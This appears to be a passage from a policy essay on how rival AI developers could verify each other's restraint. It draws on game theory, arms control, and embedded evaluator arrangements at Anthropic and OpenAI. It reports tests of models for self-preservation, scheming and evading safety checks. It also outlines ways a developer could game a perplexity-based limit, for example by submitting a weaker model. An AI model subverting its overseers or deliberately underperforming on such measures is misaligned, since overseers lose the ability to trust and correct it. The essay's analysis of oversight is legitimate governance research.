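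Faster detection can hinder cooperation when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the incentives. The firms could agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to carry on until it had proof that the other had stopped. The sooner that proof would arrive, the less a firm risks by waiting for it, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

In the paper's example, suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. Even this little trust can be enough for cooperation, because an endless race is certain to end in disaster. If news takes more than 2.3 time units to arrive on average, the firms can stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, each firm is too tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 0.56, a firm can risk stopping first because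 a rational rival would soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore give each developer a reason to let the other stop first. Faster detection also can't fully replace trust. Even if detection were instant, a firm in this example would stop first only if it thought there was at least a 5% chance that its rival was rational.

### When an honest rival looks guilty

A developer that has paused training may still release a model it finished months earlier, or use more electricity because it has more customers. Under a grim trigger strategy, a rival that mistakes this for a breach races forever, so one error ends the cooperation. If an honest partner looks guilty in 5% of rounds, cooperation under this strategy lasts only 20 rounds on average.

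The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem among cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Cartel members limit their output to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price. When the price falls, a member may have secretly sold more than its share, or customers may have bought less. In Green and Porter's model, the firms cooperate until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete fully for a fixed number of periods before cooperating again.

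In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is a response to weak demand. The firms know this and start price wars anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused every low price.

Temporary punishment works because it only has to outweigh the gain from one breach. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, with δ at 0.9, both developers watch the same alarm. It goes off in 10% of rounds when both hold back and in 60% when one of them races. After an alarm, both race for a fixed number of rounds.

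| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Average payoff if both comply | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.80 | No |
| 4 | 2.76 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.63 | Yes |
| Forever | 2.53 | Yes |

Four rounds of racing is the shortest punishment that deters cheating, and it leaves both developers better off than a longer one would. If only 30% of breaches set off the alarm, even permanent racing would not deter cheating, so a harsher response can make up for poor evidence only up to a point.

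Temporary punishment would be harder for AI developers to use than for a cartel. A cartel can restore its old prices after a price war, but developers who punish a breach by racing keep what they learn. If they race too far past the safety threshold, they may no longer want to pause when the punishment ends. Their punishments would probably have to be very short or avoid advancing capabilities, for example by withdrawing from a research-sharing deal.

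### What people do when they can't be sure

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle mistakes of this kind. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing. In the main conditions, the computer reversed one in eight of the players' choices. It told the affected player about the reversal, but the partner saw only the resulting move and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

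When a player cooperated, their partner gained between 1.5 and 4 times what the player gave up. At a ratio of 1.5, never cooperating was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds during their last four games. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds.

The experimenters then varied the error rate while keeping the ratio at 4:

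| Choices reversed | Cooperation overall | Cooperated after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A few errors did not visibly reduce cooperation, because players became slower to punish and quicker to forgive. Many wrote afterwards that they had excused a first defection because they thought it was an error. At the higher error rate, cooperation fell sharply despite this leniency.

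Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated how much various strategies would earn against the mix of strategies that people actually used. With a ratio of 4 and one choice in eight reversed, the results were:

| Strategy | Expected points per game |
|---|---|
| Punish only after two defections in a row | 29.7 |
| Copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 28.1 |
| Defect forever after one defection (grim trigger) | 24.0 |
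| Always defect | 21.0 |

Tit-for-tat does slightly worse than the more patient strategy because one mistake can lead two players to take turns retaliating. The grim trigger does much worse because mistakes are bound to happen eventually.

Patience is also easy to exploit. A player who defects every other round defects twice in a row only by accident, so a partner who waits for two defections would rarely punish them. A strategy that defected once at the start and was patient after that would have scored slightly higher than any in the table, although nobody seems to have used it. One unpunished defection is worth little in a game with many rounds, but for an AI developer it could mean an entire frontier model. A developer that announced it would overlook a rival's first breach would therefore be taking a much bigger risk.

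The benefit of forgiving also depended on the other players. When cooperation brought little benefit and many players defected, always defecting earned the most. Yet even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of rounds. They rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. Similarly, a developer that has never held back can't find out how its rivals would respond to restraint. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the experiment so far.

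In the Harvard experiment, both partners saw the same moves. Rival developers are more likely to have separate, private evidence, and neither knows what the other has seen. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three arrangements in a prisoner's dilemma that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round:

- **Perfect monitoring:** each player saw what the other had chosen.
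- **Public monitoring:** each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals.
- **Private monitoring:** the signals were just as unreliable, but each player saw only the one about the other's choice.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when signals are private, meaning that each developer sees evidence the other doesn't. Suppose OpenAI sees evidence that Anthropic has cheated, but still believes that Anthropic is holding back and would retaliate against a breach. If OpenAI races in response, Anthropic, which doesn't know about the evidence, will probably take this for an unprovoked breach and race too. OpenAI therefore does better to ignore the evidence. But if Anthropic knows that OpenAI will always ignore such evidence, Anthropic can cheat freely. In theory, the developers can cooperate only by randomising their responses in a complicated way.

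Aoyagi and colleagues found that people cooperated at similar rates under private, public and perfect monitoring, although players matched each other's choices slightly less often under private monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, none of the most common cooperative strategies overlooked a first defection, but all of them did when monitoring was noisy, whether public or private. Players were less willing to return to cooperation under private monitoring than under public monitoring.

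This is encouraging for rivals that will never share all their evidence. But a signal that arrives every round and is right 90% of the time is far better than any information one AI developer has about another's training runs. Cooperation may also be harder in larger groups. Aoyagi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which cooperation broke down among players who belonged to a group of six or 14, met a different partner each round and couldn't see what happened between the others.

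Members of the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels went to great lengths to show each other their sales rather than rely on private guesses, according to research that Aoyagi and colleagues cite. Sharing those figures must have made the cartels easier to prove, so their members presumably thought they could not cooperate without doing so.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned biological weapons without giving anyone the power to inspect. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification. They also had nine months to destroy any weapons they held or convert them to peaceful use. A member that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where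 the Soviet Union, also a member of the convention, had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The disguise was good because vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment and the treaty allowed defensive research. Data centres are hard for outsiders to judge for the same reason, since the same hardware can be used for permitted or prohibited work.

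In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak and raised the matter in 1980, but it could not prove its case, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published evidence that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

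The full programme came to light through people who had worked in it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what he knew. British and American officials then pressed the Soviet government in private and visited several sites in 1991. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme the same year. The treaty had been in force for fourteen years when Pasechnik defected. The accident at Sverdlovsk, four years after the treaty took effect, had not settled whether the Soviet Union was complying.

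By repeated-game reasoning, such a long lag should have ended everyone's restraint, but the United States never restarted its biological weapons programme. It had renounced these weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had little to lose by holding back even if the Soviet Union did not comply. An AI company has no such fallback, so its restraint depends much more on what its rivals do.

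Companies should find it harder than the Soviet Union did to keep a large programme secret. Their employees can resign, join a competitor or speak to journalists, whereas Soviet scientists could not freely leave the country and risked prison for talking. Courts can order a company to hand over documents. A company also has to sell something eventually, and a surprisingly capable product would make its rivals suspicious.

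On the other hand, a secret training run would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and it could use the same buildings, chips and engineers as permitted work. It could also give an advantage much sooner, because a hidden AI model can help build its successor, while stockpiled anthrax did not help Soviet scientists make a better weapon. If developers are only a few months apart, a breach that stays hidden for even one year might decide the race before it is discovered.

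## Partial evidence that a rival is keeping its word

Rivals can improve their chances of catching a breach without seeing everything a developer does. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of exposure was enough to deter an opportunist from faking a concession. Four independent sources of evidence can together provide that chance, even if each has only a 7% chance of exposing a breach (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%).

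They have to be independent, though. If a developer can evade all four at once, for instance by moving a project to a small team in a separate building, the combined chance may be little better than 7%.

| Source | What it can reveal | Who learns it, and how soon | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training runs, internal models, whether staff follow company rules | Evaluators within days, rivals when a report comes out | The breach may lie outside the agreed scope |
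| Shared capability measures | How strong a developer's models are | Everyone, once the developer publishes | The developer may choose a flattering test or leave out a model |
| Reciprocal testing | How a rival's models behave | The tester within weeks, the public later | The rival may have much stronger models in-house |
| Staff testimony | Secret projects and the real reasons for decisions | Whoever the employee tells, at once or never | The employee may know only part of the story or hold a grudge |
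| Outside estimates of computing power | The largest training run a developer could attempt | Anyone, often months ahead | Nobody outside can see what the chips are doing |

### The pledge to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He considered this access the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, who endorsed the essay, said OpenAI would do the same.

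Six days later, Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. It promised Accenture access "comparable to an employee's", including direct conversations with staff, but was still working out the details, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

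A sceptical rival would notice that the developer was paying Accenture. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted no frontier developer to own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. A fixed fee meets the last condition. But Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

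METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. OpenAI might discount a favourable METR report on Anthropic because of those ties, but it would have little reason to discount an unfavourable one.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations.

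Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people could not audit a frontier developer, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident supports his point. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

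Evaluators can deter a breach without reading everything. If a breach leaves traces in 1% of a company's relevant files, an evaluator who reads 30 of them at random has a 26% chance of finding one. This works only if the evaluator picks the files, because the company could reduce that chance to zero by leaving out the files with traces.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations:

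- **Apollo Research**, which has worked with OpenAI on deceptive behaviour in models, is to place six people inside the company for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It can set its own priorities within that run. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreeing its scope.
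- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

The two companies' terms differ on almost every point:

| | Anthropic's pledge and later terms | OpenAI's terms |
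|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Scope | Safety practices, commitments, incidents, models and training | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Systems | Comparable to what internal risk teams can use | Selected models, data and records |
| Staff | Evaluators can speak directly to employees | OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo can speak to, but Apollo can ask for others |
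| Right to publish | METR needs no prior approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but cannot publish some findings |
| Redaction | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment beyond its computing costs and facilities, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

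Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work. Under terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

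Such a refusal is itself evidence. Suppose a sincere developer would refuse 30% of these requests for ordinary reasons, such as confidentiality, and an opportunist would refuse 60%. If a rival was 40% confident that OpenAI was sincere, its confidence would fall to 25% after a refusal and rise to 54% after a confirmation.

The OpenAI agreements improve on some earlier ones. In June, for example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication.

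But the agreements do very little to help a rival find out whether OpenAI is holding back. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the September pledge. METR can study one training run without learning whether there is another. Transluce will see at least one internal model, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released, which are the ones rivals most need to know about. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so even the findings it can publish won't reach a rival before mid-January.

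### The charge of retreat

Critics almost immediately compared the terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can examine. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

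The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. They saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

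OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also tied the programme to the White House Accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi thought OpenAI might well be meeting the Accord's terms, but noticed that its announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger promise.

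OpenAI may still intend to keep that promise. It and Transluce already plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. But the novelty of embedded evaluation doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic gave METR far more within five weeks of making its pledge. A lawsuit could explain it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and the company's lawyers would probably want to limit what outsiders could write down. A rival cannot tell whether a company is limiting outsiders out of legal caution or to hide a training run.

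Altman's promise was at least specific enough for people to see that OpenAI had not kept it.

### What employees can reveal

Only staff can provide evidence like Balesni's account of those negotiations, which shows how little difference OpenAI's public promise had made inside the company. A rival could not have learned this from capability scores or satellite images.

A secret is more likely to come out when more people know it and when each is more willing to talk. If 500 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 39%. If the company confines the secret to 50 people, the chance falls to 5%. If all 500 know but fear lowers each person's chance of talking to 0.02%, the chance that at least one exposes the run is under 10%.

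OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three researchers for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, thezvi argued, they could discourage others from talking to the new assessors. So a rival should read less into OpenAI employees' silence than it would if they felt free to speak.

Testimony can also be wrong. A dismissed employee may be angry, and an engineer who sees a large job running may not know that it is serving customers. This is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's rule that Apollo must confirm what it hears before publishing it. But the developer is the worst party to confirm it, since it would have to certify evidence of its own breach. Apollo's other option, establishing the fact independently, is much more useful to a rival if Apollo can get the relevant records.

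### When rivals tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI called the exercise the first joint evaluation of its kind.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with dangerous activities, self-preservation and attempts to get round safety checks. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini performed about as well as Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models it tested were prone to flattery to some degree, although o3 was not, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

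OpenAI tested whether Claude models prioritized the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether users could talk them out of their safety rules, whether they invented facts, and whether they schemed. The models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

The exchange was a real concession because each company let a competitor look for embarrassing faults and publish them. It was more notable because Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of Anthropic's terms of use.

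OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models, so a determined competitor could have examined almost everything the exchange covered as a paying customer. Neither company saw the other's training runs, unreleased models or plans. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested, so a rival looking for signs of restraint would have learned about the faults of OpenAI's previous generation of models.

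Testing unreleased models would tell a rival much more, but it would also reveal what the developer was about to release. The developer could also offer its second-best model. Even neutral testers have trouble confirming that they have the right version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that this configuration worked.

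### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for making perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. To calculate it, developers divide a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

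**log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n**

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.92, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be about 2.5, so it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published values for its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training data. The last column below assumes natural logarithms.

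| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name | 50–51% |

Pachocki wanted to base OpenAI's proposed capability limits on perplexity and other measurements. He warned that AI-driven research could produce a flood of pretraining improvements as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

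*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the perplexity figures OpenAI shared included its next internal model, which was well ahead of GPT-6.2. This gave rivals a glimpse of unreleased work. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure on which to base limits. thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, but it hasn't named a specific alternative.

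Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, and those gains can be large. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 had hardly better perplexity than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made most of that progress without breaking it.

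Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. A model with a total loss (the sum before dividing by n) of 800 on a 1,000-token passage would score 0.8, close to the level where OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge. With longer tokens, the same passage might have only 800 tokens, and a model that predicted it equally well would score 1.0, slightly worse than GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of this problem.

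A developer trying to stay within a limit has an unusual incentive, because it wants its model to look worse. It could:

- leave out training data that resembles the test until after the measurement
- submit an early version of the model
- stop pretraining at the limit and put its effort into later training
- say nothing about its best model.

A developer that wanted to look strong could cheat in the opposite direction by training on the test text. OpenAI's use of private code makes accidental overlap between the training and test text less likely, but also prevents others from running the same test. The sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the way OpenAI measured perplexity had affected the shape of its published curve, which thezvi doubted but couldn't rule out.

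A shared test would need an outsider to run it and text that no developer had trained on. Embedded evaluators with access to a company's unreleased models could run it. They could also look for models the company had failed to submit, which can't be detected from a published score.

Outsiders can build a rougher measure without help from developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' results on many different tests into a single scale, without assuming anything about how much computing power went into each model. The scale can compare models that were never run on the same test. But it needs test results, so a model that a company keeps internal doesn't appear on it. Pachocki also thinks existing tests are becoming obsolete, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

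### What computing power can show

Data centres are hard to hide. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a site might hold from satellite images, planning documents and its power supply. From this they can estimate the largest training run the site could support, often months before the chips start working.

Estimates of a company's computing power are much less useful for detecting a breach. If an estimate could be wrong by 20% in either direction, a secret run that used 10% of the company's chips would fall within the margin of error. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, a run that had needed 90,000 chips would need only 30,000, and a fixed limit on chips would allow three times as much progress. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred to base pacing on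 perplexity rather than computing power (quoted by thezvi).

Outside estimates are more valuable when combined with embedded evaluators. If a company's records list 300,000 chips but outsiders think it has 450,000, the evaluators have good reason to ask where the other 150,000 are.

### Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets

A developer that is keeping its word may still have a lot to hide from competitors. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied the same problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they argued that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so states that would prefer to limit their weapons keep building them. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes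 after the Gulf War, the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

In the running example, a sincere developer has only 2 to spare, so it can't afford to lose secrets worth more than that, while an opportunist has to face at least a 25% chance of exposure. The figures here are invented to show how the two conditions interact:

| Who gets access | Chance of exposing a breach | Value of secrets lost | Result |
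|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 0 | Opportunists lie |
| Assessors with a narrow scope | 12% | 0.5 | Opportunists lie |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | 30% | 1.5 | Works |
| A rival's engineers | 60% | 6 | Sincere developers refuse |

If employee-like access exposed secrets worth 2.5 instead of 1.5, nothing in the table would work.

The trade-off may be harsher for AI than for many weapons. Someone who studies a training run may learn a method that a competitor could use within weeks, whereas counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build better ones. Evaluators can also leak secrets unintentionally. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole an access key for public models and another in which attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets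 is an obvious target. Keeping the work on the developer's own premises and hardware, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, reduces this danger.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These are all legitimate concerns, but a developer that was breaking its word could also use them as excuses. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete report. A rival would have more confidence if disputes went to a body with no connection to OpenAI.

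### Reporting compliance without revealing methods

A rival can learn whether a developer has paused without learning how the developer trains its models. An evaluator could see the detailed records and pass on only the answer to a question that the developers had accepted in advance, such as whether a company began any pretraining run above a certain size between two dates. The possible answers would be "yes", "no" and "could not determine". The third prevents a company from avoiding a bad report by withholding records.

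Reports should also come out on fixed dates. If an evaluator publishes only when it finds something, a rival can't tell whether silence means compliance or an unresolved argument over redactions. Monthly reports would reveal breaches sooner, but evaluators would have less time for each one to find a well-hidden breach.

The evaluator can tell readers how much of its answer they must take on trust. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on evidence the public could not see. Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect their conclusions. A rival wouldn't see the missing evidence, but it would know which findings depended on it.

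Tests can also protect both sides' secrets through secure computation, which lets an evaluator and a developer get a joint result without showing each other their inputs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that one such calculation, for a confidential biosecurity test, took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement that hides an evaluator's questions from Google. Hiding the questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it doesn't show that the model being tested is the developer's best.

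Having the same evaluator answer the same question at each company would help, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its access at Anthropic is probably broad enough to check whether pretraining stopped on 30 November. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single reinforcement learning run, so it could not give a rival the same assurance.

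## Small unilateral steps that invite reciprocation

A developer that can't check whether a rival has kept a large promise can start with an act of restraint so small that the developer would lose little if the rival took advantage of it. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this for the nuclear arms race in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called his method GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as "an arms race in reverse".

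Arms races also proceed by unilateral steps. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the theory behind such proposals, quotes the argument that no international agreement produced the Cold War build-up, and that each side added weapons because it knew or suspected that the other was doing so. Osgood thought that the same habit of answering the other side's moves could lead both sides to reduce their arsenals.

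### How GRIT works

Osgood's rules amount to a procedure that one side can begin without the other's agreement:

1. It says publicly that it wants to reduce tension, then announces a first step and when it will happen.
2. It invites the other side to respond, but doesn't demand a response or dictate what it should be.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has responded, and in a way the other side can see.
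4. If nothing happens, it takes a few more small steps, preferably in different areas.
5. If the other side takes advantage, it retaliates just enough to undo the damage, then goes back to making offers.
6. If the other side reciprocates, it takes a bigger step.

Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself.

The announcement matters because a rival could otherwise mistake the step for weakness or coincidence. If a developer quietly delayed a model, for instance, its rivals might assume it had run into technical trouble. A schedule lets the rival test whether the developer does what it said it would. If the developer doesn't demand a particular response, the rival can choose a step it is able to take, and its leaders can reciprocate without appearing to give in.

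According to Harvard's Belfer Center, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes it, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These aims conflict. In the earlier example, a developer had to give up at least 5 to keep opportunists from copying its concession. Anyone can give up 0.5, so a single small step is weak evidence about the developer that takes it. That developer may learn more from how its rival responds.

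### Why it helps to start small

Suppose again that A and B are racing, and A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is sincere. Full mutual restraint would leave A 2 better off than it is now, and restraining fully while B races would leave it 2 worse off. These are the gaps in the assurance table, where A gets 4, 2 and 0. If A restrains fully in a single step, its expected gain is:

**0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4**

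A should therefore keep racing. (It would need only a 50% chance here, compared with two-thirds in the earlier formula, because B now holds back only in response to A. In the earlier formula, A could hope to race against a restrained rival.)

Now suppose A begins with a tenth of full restraint and continues only if B answers. A sincere rival would answer every step until both reached full restraint. An opportunist that exploited the first step would cost A only 0.2:

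**0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.68**

A trusts B no more than before, but a mistake now costs it a tenth as much.

This assumes that an opportunist exploits the first step it is offered. A patient one would reciprocate the small steps and wait to exploit the largest. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, it would gain 0.2 by exploiting a first step of 10%, but 1.9 by reciprocating that step and then exploiting a second step of 90%.

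The table below compares four plans. A gains twice the size of each step that B reciprocates and loses twice the size of each step that B exploits. A stops as soon as B exploits a step.

| A's plan | A's expected gain if opportunists exploit the first step | A's expected gain if opportunists wait for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 10%, then 90% | +0.68 | −0.16 |
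| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | +0.68 | +1.04 |
| Ten steps of 10% | +0.68 | +1.76 |

The second plan fails against a patient opportunist because A gains 0.2 from the first step and then loses 1.8. In the longer plans, the opportunist has to reciprocate for most of the steps before it cheats, and A keeps the benefit of those steps. If A can take only two steps, its safest choice is to make the first step a third of the total. It can then expect to gain at least 0.4 whichever step an opportunist exploits.

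Economists have reached similar conclusions with more careful models. Joel Watson, in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), studied partners who might betray each other and who raise the stakes of their relationship over time. Partners who want to cooperate can do so, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start small enough.

In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much of a fixed total was at stake in each round. Starting small encouraged cooperation, though the stakes in the second round should not be too much larger than in the first. In a later experiment with Michael Kuhn, they let players choose the split themselves. The players learned to start small, and they gained more from it than players who had the same split imposed on them.

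But small steps reduce A's risk only if A can see whether B has reciprocated. If an opportunist can pretend to hold back at every step, it exploits the whole series, and A loses 2 however many steps A divides its restraint into. A's expected gain is then −0.4, the same as if it had restrained fully at once. Small steps are therefore much safer when B reciprocates visibly, such as by letting in an evaluator or withholding a release.

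A's exposure also has to be temporary, as it is with a six-week delay. Permanent cuts in the pace of development add up, so an opportunist that cheated after the last cut would exploit all of them together. A could then lose close to the full 2, which might outweigh whatever it had gained along the way.

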